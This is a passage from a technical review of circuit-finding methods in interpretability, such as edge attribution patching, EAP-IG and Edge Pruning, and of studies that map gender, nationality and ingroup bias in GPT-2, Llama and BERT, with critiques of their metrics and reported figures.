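| EAP, gradient at the corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, five blends | 0.96 | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| EAP-IG, very many blends | 0.87 | 0.33 | 1.2 |

Patching both edges together lowers b by 1.2. With enough blends, EAP-IG divides exactly this amount between the two edges, while the effects from exact patching add up to more or less than 1.2, depending on the starting point. So EAP-IG gives each edge a share of their joint effect, close to the average of the two exact measurements, rather than an estimate of the effect of a single patch.

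This may help to explain why Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG often gives better circuits than EAP, even though its estimates of single-edge effects are not consistently closer to the true ones. Its estimates do correlate better with exact patching than EAP's on all six of their tasks, with correlations above 0.8 on each. EAP-IG's list of the most important edges also agrees better with the list from exact patching, though only for about the top 50.

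A drawback of blending is that it gives the model vectors that never occurred in training. For example, a vector halfway between "nurse" and "man" corresponds to no word. Syed and colleagues traced their largest estimation errors to edges from the token vectors, and they suspect that the model behaves abnormally on averages of these vectors.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces

To compare circuits, one needs a score for them. Faithfulness compares the metric M for the circuit, with every edge outside it set to its corrupted value, with the metric for the full model:

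faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(empty circuit)) / (M(full model) − M(empty circuit))

The empty circuit has every edge corrupted, which is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it gives the same value as the full model. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour. In the toy network, a circuit that keeps only a → output, a → b and b → output has a logit difference of 2.6, compared with 3.8 for the full network, so its faithfulness is 0.68. (The choice of what to put on the edges outside the circuit can change this number a great deal.)

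A high faithfulness score can overstate how much of the bias a circuit reproduces. In the nurse example, the logit difference is about 2.0 on the clean prompt and −2.6 on the prompt with "man". A circuit that makes the two pronouns equally likely, and so shows no bias, has a faithfulness of 2.6/4.6, or 0.57. At 0.85, the level that Hanna and colleagues aim for, the logit difference is 1.3, so the circuit makes "she" 3.7 times as likely as "he", about half the ratio in the full model.

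Hanna and colleagues included this gender task in their tests on GPT-2 small, using 986 sentences split equally between male- and female-stereotyped professions. Among circuits of up to 500 edges, those chosen by exact patching were more faithful than those chosen by EAP or EAP-IG, but both gradient methods still reached a faithfulness of more than 0.8. On name completion, the gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

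Averaging the gradient helped most on other tasks. When the model had to name the country a capital belongs to, EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every circuit size. When the model had to choose between "is" and "are", EAP failed completely until the circuit had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer too low, and the rest of the circuit hardly works without that edge.

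Hanna and colleagues also tested each circuit on the other tasks. Two circuits can share many components and still perform poorly on each other's tasks. The circuit for naming a thing's category ("diamonds, and other" continues with "gems") has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit also reproduces a moderate part of the gender bias, probably because it is large. A faithful circuit for gender bias may therefore consist largely of edges that many predictions require.

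### Learning which edges to keep

EAP scores each edge as if the others stayed in place. Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, evaluates the edges together by learning a mask. The mask is like that of Yan and colleagues, but it has one number for each edge instead of each head or neuron. This takes a lot of memory because every component receives its own mixture of inputs, so the model has to store each earlier component's output separately instead of adding them all into one residual stream.

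Yan and colleagues trained their mask to maximize the effect. Edge Pruning instead optimizes for a small set of edges that matches the full model's predictions, so its objective doesn't favor the kind of mixture that produced an effect in the tens of millions in Yan's search.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on four tasks in GPT-2 small, including completing "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Unlike earlier work, they tested the circuits on sentences that weren't used to find them. On this task, Edge Pruning was about as faithful as ACDC and EAP when the circuits were large, and more faithful when they were small. The difference was clearer for name completion with 30 sentence templates, where the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many edges to be equally faithful. In CodeLlama-13B, Edge Pruning found circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions that match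 the full model with 0.04% of its edges. That is still about 1,550 edges, which is a lot for a person to interpret.

### The methods on a common benchmark

Most of these comparisons come from people testing their own method. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provide fixed prompt pairs and a hidden test set for name completion, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. None of the tasks concerns social bias. They find a circuit at each of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compute

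distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges. Lower is better. Some of their results, with name completion for the first three columns and multiple choice for the others, are:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen, object colours | Llama, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
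| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – |
| Gradient scores for whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The learned mask is uniform gradient sampling, a method related to Edge Pruning. A dash marks a combination that took too much time or memory. Selecting edges works far better than selecting whole components, mainly because selecting a component includes all its outgoing edges.

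Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG performs best on average, but its lead on this measure is small. Over the eleven combinations of task and model, the mean distance is 0.068 for EAP-IG and 0.075 for EAP, and EAP would be slightly ahead if name completion in Qwen were excluded. EAP-IG does much better on the benchmark's other measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, where it beats EAP in all eleven cases. That measure favours circuits that produce as much of the behaviour as possible, so for bias, a circuit would score higher for being more biased than the model it is meant to explain.

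The distance is also a poor measure of how well a method finds small circuits. The integral gives every percentage point of circuit size the same weight, so half of the score comes from circuits with more than half of the edges. Suppose a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges and were perfect from 2% upwards. Its distance would be about 0.014, among the best in the table, although its circuits of up to 325 edges in GPT-2 small would recover nothing. Differences between 0.01 and 0.03 could therefore hide large differences at the sizes people can hope to interpret.

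The weak results for exact patching in Qwen are surprising, since the other scores are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few prompts, because the method is slow, and that the effects of patching edges one at a time poorly predict the effect of patching them together. Exact patching also did badly on a model that they trained to contain a known circuit. They scored how well each method ranked the true edges above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EAP scored 0.73 and EAP-IG 0.71, but exact patching scored 0.28. Using too few prompts should add noise and move the score towards 0.5, so it can hardly be the whole explanation.

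A shared task later in 2025 invited other teams to improve on these numbers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants and of Edge Pruning, which it had started from EAP-IG scores. For name completion in GPT-2 small, this raised the area under the faithfulness curve from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43, while the distance stayed at 0.03.

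Another team scored whole paths from input to output rather than edges. Their method gave a distance of 0.02 for name completion in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, which is not much better than random.

The entry by Nikankin and colleagues is the most relevant to bias. They found that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive for some prompts and negative for others within the same task. They recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the prompts and discarded edges whose sign was not consistent. Together with changes to how they chose among the remaining edges, this gave some of the lowest distances in the comparison, such as 0.01 for name completion in Qwen. In one case it did much worse than EAP-IG, with a distance of 0.45 rather than 0.14 on the colour questions in Llama. In a study of gender, an edge might favour "she" after some professions and "he" after others. Discarding it would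 make the circuit more stable but hide a real difference between professions.

### Correcting the estimates

Running an exact patch on every edge is out of the question in a large model, so it would help to know which gradient scores to distrust. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work this out for single components such as heads. If patching changes an activation by δ, then

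true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. H is far too large to write down, but one can get the product Hδ by differentiating g · δ once more, at the cost of an extra backward pass.

The second term serves both as a correction and as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

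R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |g · δ|)

which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. If R is near 0 the estimate is probably fine, and if it is near 1 the estimate could have the wrong sign. Suppose that the metric is x² and patching changes x from 2 to 0. The gradient is 4, so attribution patching estimates a fall of 8. The correction is 4, which gives the true fall of 4, and R is 0.5. They propose to score all components with ordinary gradients, flag those with a high R and correct only those.

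They also found that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the activation function alone led to errors above 750%. A neuron or head can therefore have low curvature itself and still have an unreliable score.

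A single correction can overshoot when the change is large, so one can divide the patch into several steps and correct each separately. With five steps, this reduced the error in Llama 3.1 8B by 82%, the largest improvement they report. It also recovered known heads better for name completion and the "greater than" task. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models of this size. EAP-IG takes little compute because it blends the whole prompt and scores all edges from the same few runs. The correction follows one component at a time, so the compute it needs grows with the number of components to correct.

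The theory assumes that the metric changes smoothly. In the toy network, the ReLU has no curvature on either side of its corner, so the correction for the edge from a to b and R are both 0, and the wrong estimate of 1.6 appears reliable. Dividing the patch into five steps would lower the estimate to 1.28. The assumption is reasonable for most current transformers, which use smoother functions than the ReLU.

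Even a perfect correction would only reproduce exact patching of single components, which misses the interactions between them. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the number of computations needed to measure these interactions grows with the square of the number of components. Exact patching didn't always give the best circuits in the benchmark, so better estimates of it can solve only part of the problem.

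Even with better estimates, the result would depend on the prompts. Zhang and Wang cite work by Méloux and colleagues that found results to be unstable when researchers varied the prompts or the method's settings. For a bias circuit, a simple precaution is to repeat the search on different subsets of professions and templates and report only the edges that recur.

### Searching without a corrupted prompt

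Some recent methods don't require choosing a corrupted prompt. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) look for what stays the same across paraphrases. They compute how the loss on a task would change with each of the model's weights, average these gradients over several paraphrases of a prompt, and repeat this for many prompts. They then use singular value decomposition, separately for each layer's attention heads and MLP weights, to find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation between the averaged gradients. A head scores highly if the gradients in its layer consistently point the same way and the head has a large share of those directions.

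The ranking did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, or better, on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M. Its ten highest-ranked heads for name completion all belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. This is impressive for a method that uses no corrupted prompts during the search, although the evaluation still uses corrupted activations.

However, it ranks heads and MLP weights without finding the edges between them. It also considers only the weights that determine what a head copies, not those that determine where the head attends. Another difficulty for bias is that paraphrases of "The nurse said that" share much besides the stereotype. A head that the model needs to predict any pronoun would also have consistent gradients, and only a contrast with another noun could distinguish it from a head that responds to "nurse".

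Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also need no second prompt in *ADAG*, but they trace individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the top next-word scores and keep the neurons whose result exceeds 0.5% of the total. An algorithm then groups neurons that respond to similar words and favour similar outputs, and a language model describes each group. Other models test the descriptions by using them to predict the neurons' scores. In one example, they found groups of neurons responsible for the harmful medical advice the model gives in response to a particular prompt. For the nurse sentence, the descriptions could suggest what hundreds of neurons have in common, but testing whether those neurons respond to the stereotype would still require replacing "nurse" and patching them.

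## What have connection-level maps of social bias found?

Hanna and colleagues used gender bias mainly as a test case for comparing search methods. Two other studies use edge attribution patching to map social bias itself. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, looked for the edges behind nationality and gender bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 7B. Prama and colleagues took a similar approach to "us versus them" bias and added Llama-3 8B. Both studies conclude that a small part of the network produces the bias, that this part changes with the prompts and with further training, and that disrupting it harms other abilities. Their numbers support these conclusions less firmly than their wording suggests.

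### The prompts and how the studies score them

To test nationality bias, Chandna and colleagues used prompts such as "Afghan people are so" for 224 nationalities, along with a second version that begins with "As expected,". To test gender bias, they used prompts such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised" for 320 professions. A model can continue these with "him" or "her". They corrupted the prompts in two ways, replacing the nationality or profession with either a meaningless string such as "abc" or a word for which the models showed little bias ("Emirati" for nationalities and "broadcaster" for professions).

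They scored the ten most likely next words. For nationality, they added each word to the prompt and had a sentiment classifier label the resulting sentence. For gender, they used lists of male and female words. They then tried two metrics:

L₁ = probability of positive (or male) words − probability of negative (or female) words

L₂ = probability of positive (or male) words

Prama and colleagues use the same two formulas, but measure sentiment with a list of 10,219 words scored for happiness from 1 to 9. Words scoring above 6 count as positive and those below 4 as negative. Their 660 prompts combine 165 identities, including Hindus, nurses and Yankees fans, with four sentence frames, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" and "Consider yourself liberals. We deserve". The outgroup versions replace "we" or "us" with "they" or "them".

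In longer texts, the models are more positive about "us" than about "them". Prama and colleagues generated 30-token continuations for 75 matched pairs of prompts per model, and the average sentiment was 0.22 to 0.23 for ingroup prompts and 0.12 to 0.17 for outgroup prompts. But they searched for circuits using only the next word, where the difference is reversed. L₁ is higher for outgroup prompts in all four models (0.246 to 0.293, compared with 0.175 to 0.277 for ingroup prompts), which by the definition of L₁ means the models are slightly more positive about "them". The prompts may partly explain this, since it is unclear who "they" are after "Consider yourself liberals."

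Both studies chose the metric and corruption that left the smallest gap between a circuit and the full model. Chandna and colleagues chose L₂ with the neutral word, and Prama and colleagues chose L₁ with "abc". An absolute gap is a poor basis for this choice because the two metrics have different scales. In Prama and colleagues' results, L₂ has the smaller gap as a share of the full model's score in six of the eight comparisons that use "abc". Some of the gaps Chandna and colleagues report must also be wrong. They give L₂ gaps of 1.06 and 1.33 for gender in Llama-2, but L₂ is a probability, so two values cannot differ by more than 1.

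The choice of "abc" has a larger consequence for the study of "us versus them", because the resulting circuits don't isolate the effect of changing "we" to "they". For the ingroup circuit, the clean prompt is "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" and the corrupted prompt is "Consider yourself abc. We are so". Both contain "we", so the circuit shows how the identity affects the sentiment of the next word when the sentence says "we". The outgroup circuit shows the same for "they". The other corruption does isolate the effect of changing the pronoun, but Prama and colleagues used it only in their first comparison.

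### Two maps of the same models

The two studies share three models, and both searched for edges behind the continuation of sentences ending in "are so". They found the important edges mainly in these layers:

| Model | Layers (from 0) | Chandna and colleagues | Prama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0–11 | 2–6 | From about 4, with a peak at 8–9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0–35 | 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 | From about 18, with a peak near 25 |
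| Llama-2 7B | 0–31 | 0–11 and 30–31 | 16–23, with a peak near 20 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0–31 | – | 14–23 and 28–31 |

For Llama-2, the two sets of layers do not overlap. The difference could reflect the kind of bias, but the studies also differ in their metric, corruption and scoring of edges. Prama and colleagues score an edge into a head by its effect on the head's value input, so they don't count edges that only change where the head attends. In Chandna's map of GPT-2 Small, two of the three strongest edges for male-stereotyped professions run from the token vectors to the key and query inputs of one first-layer head, which determine where it attends. Running both scoring methods on both sets of prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the kind of bias.

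Chandna and colleagues say bias is encoded in "certain layers only", but the ranges they give cover 14 of 32 layers in Llama-2 and 5 of 12 in GPT-2 Small. They also count edges without weighting them by score. In GPT-2 Small, the strongest edge for nationality runs from the last MLP layer to the logits, outside their range of layers 2 to 6. In GPT-2 Large, the edge from the last MLP layer to the logits comes first in all eight of their rankings, for both nationality and gender. This edge contributes directly to every prediction, so its high score is weak evidence about bias. Edges from the token vectors to the first layer are similarly uninformative, because any difference between the two prompts has to enter the model there.

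Prama and colleagues describe a circuit with three stages: an early pathway for the framing of the group, a middle stage in which attention heads route information, and a late stage that evaluates it. They base this description on diagrams of at most 60 edges. The procedure that selects these edges adds more wherever a component lacks an input or an output. To reduce clutter, they also redrew some edges of MLP layers as if they passed through the strongest attention head in the same layer. The diagrams therefore show an unbroken chain and a prominent role for attention partly because of how they were drawn. Prama and colleagues also did not separately test what any of the three stages does.

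### How much of the bias the edges account for

To test whether a few edges are enough, Prama and colleagues kept the 30 highest-scoring edges, ablated the rest and measured how far L₁ moved from its value in the full model. They report the absolute difference, which leaves open whether the circuit scored too low or too high. If it scored too low, it recovered between 14 and 39% of the ingroup score:

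| Model | Full model | Gap with 30 edges | Share recovered | Fall when patching the top 1% | Fall with random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.168 | 39% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 | 14% | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 | 19% | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 | 36% | 35.6% | 9.9% |

For outgroup prompts, the same calculation gives 15 to 31%. Prama and colleagues call this a substantial portion of the bias signal, which seems too strong. The 30 edges may contribute little even to these shares. If ablation gives the other edges their values from the corrupted prompt, a circuit with no edges behaves like the full model on "Consider yourself abc. We are so", and many positive words could follow that prompt too. The faithfulness score that Hanna and colleagues use subtracts the result for a circuit with no edges, but Prama and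 colleagues do not report it.

But 30 edges are less than 0.1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges, which is 325 to 650 in that model. The large gaps therefore show only that these 30 edges don't reproduce most of the bias, not that the bias is spread throughout the network.

The main evidence for localization is how steeply the EAP score falls when Prama and colleagues remove the highest-scoring edges first. In GPT-2 Small and Llama-3, it falls by at least 90% within the first 5% of edges. But they also used this score to rank the edges, so the drop shows only that a few edges have most of the total score, whatever happens to the model's output when they are removed.

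The last two columns of the table show the change in the bias itself. Patching the top 1% of edges lowered it two to four times as much as patching an equal number of random edges, so the ranking does find edges that matter more than others. But in GPT-2 Small, patching the top 5% lowered the bias by only 5.7%, compared with the 90% or more in the curve. In the Llama models, patching ten times as many edges had hardly any further effect, and the reduction in Llama-3 stayed at about 35%. The remaining edges could matter little, or they could compensate. Comparing these reductions with those from corrupting every edge would help distinguish the two explanations.

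Chandna and colleagues plot the bias metric rather than the EAP score, which avoids the circularity. The metric falls by more than 90% when they ablate 40% of the top edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, but the same drop requires ablating 60% in GPT-2 Large. If these are shares of all edges in the network, 40% of GPT-2 Small is about 13,000 edges, which is a large number. Removing the same number of random edges might also have destroyed the bias, but they did not test this.

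### Other wordings and other groups

Chandna and colleagues found very little overlap between the important edges for "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", so a map of nationality bias made from one sentence may not hold for others. For gender, the edges for the "mistake" and "miracle" sentences overlap substantially, although those sentences differ more in meaning than the two nationality sentences do. This is possibly because overlap depends on the form of the sentence. The two gender sentences have identical structure, while "As expected," adds a phrase at the beginning.

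The added phrase also changes the bias. With the shorter prompt, GPT-2 Small favours positive continuations for 92 nationalities and negative ones for 132. Adding "As expected," changes these counts to 141 and 83, so at least 49 nationalities must have switched from negative to positive. In GPT-2 Large, the number of nationalities with positive continuations falls from 139 to 69. Some of the difference between the circuits may therefore reflect a real change in behaviour. Llama-2 favours negative continuations for only 8 of the 224 nationalities with either wording, so its circuit for negative bias rests on very few examples.

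Chandna and colleagues report that the nationality and gender circuits share few or no edges, and they call the model's representations of bias "modular and specialized". (The overlap cannot be zero in GPT-2 Large, where the same edge ranks first for both.) But the two sets of prompts also differ in sentence structure and in the words that count towards the metric. One set leads to an adjective and the other to a pronoun. Circuits for tasks this different might share few edges even if neither task involved bias. Testing for specialization would require using the same sentence frame and changing only the kind of group.

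Different kinds of bias have more in common at the level of neurons. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) compares MLP neurons by how their activations differ between demographic variants of a prompt. In two small Llama models, about 34 to 49% of the top 1% of neurons for one category of bias were also in the top 1% for another (a Jaccard similarity of 0.20 to 0.32). Gender was the most distinct category. As with probes, these differences in activation do not show that the neurons affect the output.

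Prama and colleagues compared the 300 highest-scoring edges in the "we" circuit with those in the "they" circuit. The overlap was 76% in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. Two random sets of 300 edges would share about 0.9% in GPT-2 Small and 0.05% or less in the others, so the larger number of edges in the bigger models does not explain the fall in overlap. They suggest that larger models use more separate pathways for the two conditions. But four models from two families are little evidence for this, and the overlaps in Llama-2 and Llama-3 are quite different even though the models have almost the same number of parameters.

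The comparison with random edges is also easy to pass. Zhang and colleagues found that early attention heads in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M take part in many different tasks, while later layers are more specialized. Any two circuits in the same model are therefore likely to share more edges than random sets would. The circuits for "we" and "they" should share many, because the prompts differ in a single word. A circuit for completing the same sentences with a neutral word would be a better baseline for the overlap.

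### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Chandna and colleagues tested whether a map of a model's important edges still describes the model after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned all three models on Shakespeare, which they describe as leaving the bias unchanged, but the important edges for nationality changed noticeably. Those edges also changed when the training text consisted of positive statements about every country.

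Prama and colleagues also used Shakespeare, and separately fine-tuned the models to reduce "us versus them" bias. The debiasing procedure combines instruction training with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then counted how many of the original 300 edges were still among the top 300. The results vary widely:

- In GPT-2 Small, 88 to 92% of the edges remained after Shakespeare and 98% after debiasing.
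- In GPT-2 Large, only 10% of the outgroup edges remained after Shakespeare. After debiasing, the ingroup and outgroup circuits stayed fairly stable, but the circuit computed from both sets of prompts together did not.
- In Llama-2, 2% of the ingroup edges remained after Shakespeare, while the other circuits changed less.
- In Llama-3, about half of the edges remained after Shakespeare. After debiasing, none of the ingroup edges remained, but the combined circuit kept 84%.

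It is hard to find a single explanation for this. Training on Shakespeare has no obvious connection with attitudes towards "us", but it replaced almost the whole ingroup circuit in Llama-2. The debiasing result in GPT-2 Large is especially odd, since if the ranking for each set of prompts is stable, one would expect the ranking based on both sets to be stable too. The cutoff at 300 edges may contribute, because if many edges have similar scores, small changes in those scores can replace a large part of the list. Neither study repeated the search with the same weights on different samples of prompts, which would show how much the list depends on the sample.

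A stable list of edges is also weaker evidence of a stable mechanism than it seems, because fine-tuning can change what passes along an edge that stays on the list. Debiasing could therefore have worked in GPT-2 Small despite the 98% overlap, as Prama and colleagues note.

An earlier study asked the same question about neurons and heads. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, applied the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues to GPT-2 small before and after debiasing. One debiasing method trained the model on text in which they had swapped gendered words, and the other increased dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. They also fine-tuned each version to detect toxic comments. The average total effects were:

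| Model | No debiasing | Swapped words | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 2.865 | 2.046 | 1.858 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.092 |

By this measure, learning to detect toxic comments reduced gender bias by 96%, far more than either method designed for the purpose. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that fine-tuning may act as an additional debiasing phase. A likelier explanation is that the model lost much of its ability to predict pronouns. A model that treats "he" and "she" equally after "nurse", but still strongly expects "he" after "man", would have a large total effect. A value near zero means that even "man" and "woman" hardly change the prediction. The fine-tuned models score about as low as the untrained GPT-2 small that Vig and colleagues tested. (The averages also need some caution, because the overall figure of 2.865 is lower than the figures for both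 male professions, 3.964, and female professions, 30.227.)

In all versions of the model, the neurons with the largest effects were in the word embedding and the first layer, as expected, since the replaced word enters the model there. These neurons also changed most after fine-tuning. The attention heads with the largest effects were much less consistent across versions. The top three were in layer 0 in the original model, in layers 1 and 5 after training on swapped words, and in layer 10 after fine-tuning on toxic comments. Jeoung and Diesner use one pair of sentences to describe how these heads attend, which is too little to establish what the heads do. But their finding that further training changes which heads rank highest agrees with the later results for edges.

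### Damage to other abilities

Both edge studies conclude that bias shares its pathways with general language ability. Chandna and colleagues corrupted the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2. They tested the models on judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and on recognising names of people, places and organisations. Performance fell in nearly every case, and they describe a fundamental trade-off between reducing bias and keeping other abilities.

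These falls in performance do not look much like a trade-off, since they were not larger where bias fell more. For the "As expected," prompts in Llama-2, corrupting the edges reduced bias by 35.4% and changed both test results by only 0.01%. For the two gender sentences in GPT-2 Small, bias fell by 20 to 22% and test performance by less than 3%. In GPT-2 Large, corrupting the gender edges reduced bias by only 1 to 3% but lowered CoLA performance by 6 to 10%. Without a comparison with random edges, it is unclear how much of the damage is specific to these circuits.

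Chandna and colleagues also corrupted the CoLA sentences severely, replacing every noun with "XYZ" and patching in the resulting activations. Any edge that carries information about nouns could therefore affect the judgement of grammar, even if a quite different part of its signal matters for bias.

For comparison, Prama and colleagues also patched an equal number of other edges, sampled at random from those that were highly active. They tested the models on CoLA, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and WikiText-2 (predicting Wikipedia text). Patching the top 1% of bias edges in Llama-3 lowered performance by 20.7% on CoLA and 54.0% on HellaSwag, while patching the random edges lowered it by 19.0% and 50.4%. Across four models and three edge counts, patching the bias edges lowered performance less than patching the random ones in 8 of 12 comparisons on CoLA and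 7 of 12 on HellaSwag.

Patching the bias edges did less damage on WikiText-2 than patching random edges in all 12 comparisons. Damage was measured as the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. In GPT-2 Small, patching the top 1% of edges raised perplexity by about 440, while patching the same number of random edges raised it by nearly 1.6 million. Giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would produce a perplexity of only 50,257, so the random patches left the model far worse than uniform guessing. Yet they lowered the bias score by just 1.6%. These two results may not be comparable, because the bias test swaps one identity for a placeholder, while the corruption of ordinary text may be much more drastic.

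Some of the perplexity figures also look unreliable. Prama and colleagues report that patching 5% of the bias edges led to perplexity increases of 24,092.63 for GPT-2 Large, 35,092.63 for Llama-2 and 47,092.63 for Llama-3. At 10%, the increases were 140,336.20, 180,336.20 and 210,336.20. Separate measurements on three models would almost never agree in their last five or six digits, so these values probably contain a recording or copying error.

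The experiments show that replacing activations along these edges is a poor way to remove bias without harming the model. But patching other active edges did as much harm or more, so the experiments don't show that bias is especially entangled with language ability. If anything, the WikiText-2 results suggest the opposite. A test for entanglement would need a control set of edges with a similar effect on some unrelated behaviour, and equally mild corruptions in the bias and language tests. If patching the bias edges still harmed language ability more than patching the control edges, that would be evidence that bias and language ability depend on the same connections.

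## Does a head that scores high for bias carry bias?

Many studies of bias score attention heads instead of edges. A model has far fewer heads than edges, and researchers can read a head's attention weights without intervening. Some scores record how strongly a head attends from one word to another, some estimate how the result of an association test would change without the head, and some compare the head's output in fair and unfair answers. A high score is good evidence of bias only if nothing else about the prompts or answers could have produced it.

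### Attention weights between words

BERT has 144 heads in its base version, and Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Gender Bias in Transformer-based Models*, looked for gender bias in how strongly occupations attend to pronouns. For a sentence such as "She accompanied him on stage before becoming a nurse", they add up the attention from "nurse" to male pronouns (M) and to female pronouns (F) and compute

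bias = (M − F) / √(M² + F²)

They then swap the pronouns, repeat the calculation and multiply the two results. If M is 0.01 and F is 0.03 in the original sentence, and M is 0.015 and F is 0.02 after the swap, the two values are −0.63 and −0.20, and their product is 0.13. A positive product counts as bias. If "nurse" simply attended more to whichever pronoun came first, the values would have opposite signs and the product would be negative.

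The swap therefore accounts for word order, but nothing in the formula depends on which gender people associate with the occupation. A head that attends more to female pronouns from "nurse" and "carpenter" alike would count as biased for both. Li and colleagues also replaced the trained attention matrices in their detector with identity matrices, so their scores reflect how similar the vectors at two words are, not the weights that BERT uses. They averaged the scores over 60,548 Wikipedia sentences and concluded that the query and key matrices introduce the most gender bias. They did not change the model to test whether its output depended on those matrices.

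Even a model's real attention weights are not enough to establish whether a head carries bias, because a head can attend to "nurse" without copying anything about gender. To find out whether a weight affects the output, one has to change the weight and see whether the output changes.

Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, did this using a method called ATLAS. Each prompt mentions two people and ends with an ambiguous question. For example, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. They measure the attention from the last token to each person and average it over the heads in a layer, so the method locates layers rather than single heads. In the three highest-ranked layers, they multiply the attention to the favoured person by a factor between 0.01 and 1. For each prompt, they search for the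 factor that brings the two answers closest to equal probability.

Their score is the average of exp(1 − b), where b is the probability of the favoured answer divided by that of the other. The score is 1 when the two answers are always equally likely. On questions about age, scaling the attention raised GPT-J's score from 0.309 to 0.746. If every prompt had the same ratio, b would have fallen from about 2.2 to 1.3. Scaling the top-ranked layers worked better than scaling random, middle-ranked or bottom-ranked layers. In GPT-J, the top-ranked layers are around layer 20 of 28, which fits Geva and colleagues' finding that information about an entity reaches the last position in the middle and upper layers.

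The experiment shows that these layers affect which person the model names, but not that they contain the stereotype. Lowering the attention to "grandfather" would probably make that answer less likely even if the text had stated that he was the one struggling with the phone. Adiga and colleagues also tried ranking layers by the difference in attention to the two people, but ranking by attention to the favoured person alone gave better results. This suggests the method finds layers that read the answer, whatever made the model favour it. A useful control would apply the same scaling to questions that the text answers.

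### Gradients of an association test

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, estimate what a head contributes to a bias metric instead of looking at its attention. The metric is the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which compares the vectors that a model produces for different words. For each word w, such as "emotional", it computes

s(w) = mean cosine similarity to female words − mean cosine similarity to male words

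The SEAT score is the average of s over words with a female stereotype minus the average over words with a male stereotype, divided by the standard deviation of s over all these words. Yang and colleagues multiply the output of each head by a mask m, which is 1 in the normal model. The head's bias score is the derivative of the absolute SEAT score with respect to m. If the bias score is positive, reducing m slightly would weaken the association.

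Scoring every head this way takes only one forward and one backward pass. Like edge attribution patching, the method relies on a local slope, and the slope at m = 1 may not predict the effect of removing the head by setting m to 0.

In BERT, most of the 144 scores were close to zero and a few were much higher. The 45 heads with positive scores were spread over all layers. In GPT-2 small, more heads had clearly negative scores, so removing them should make the association stronger.

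To check the scores, Yang and colleagues took 500 Reddit sentences containing a stereotype, such as one that calls women emotional, and replaced the gendered word with its counterpart. In BERT, the heads with positive scores attended more to the original gendered word than to its replacement (t = 3.18), while the other heads showed no significant difference (t = −1.48). This is some evidence that the scores reflect stereotypes, but the tests only compare each group's difference with zero and don't compare the two groups with each other.

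They also masked heads and measured both SEAT and pseudo-perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text:

| Heads masked in BERT | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
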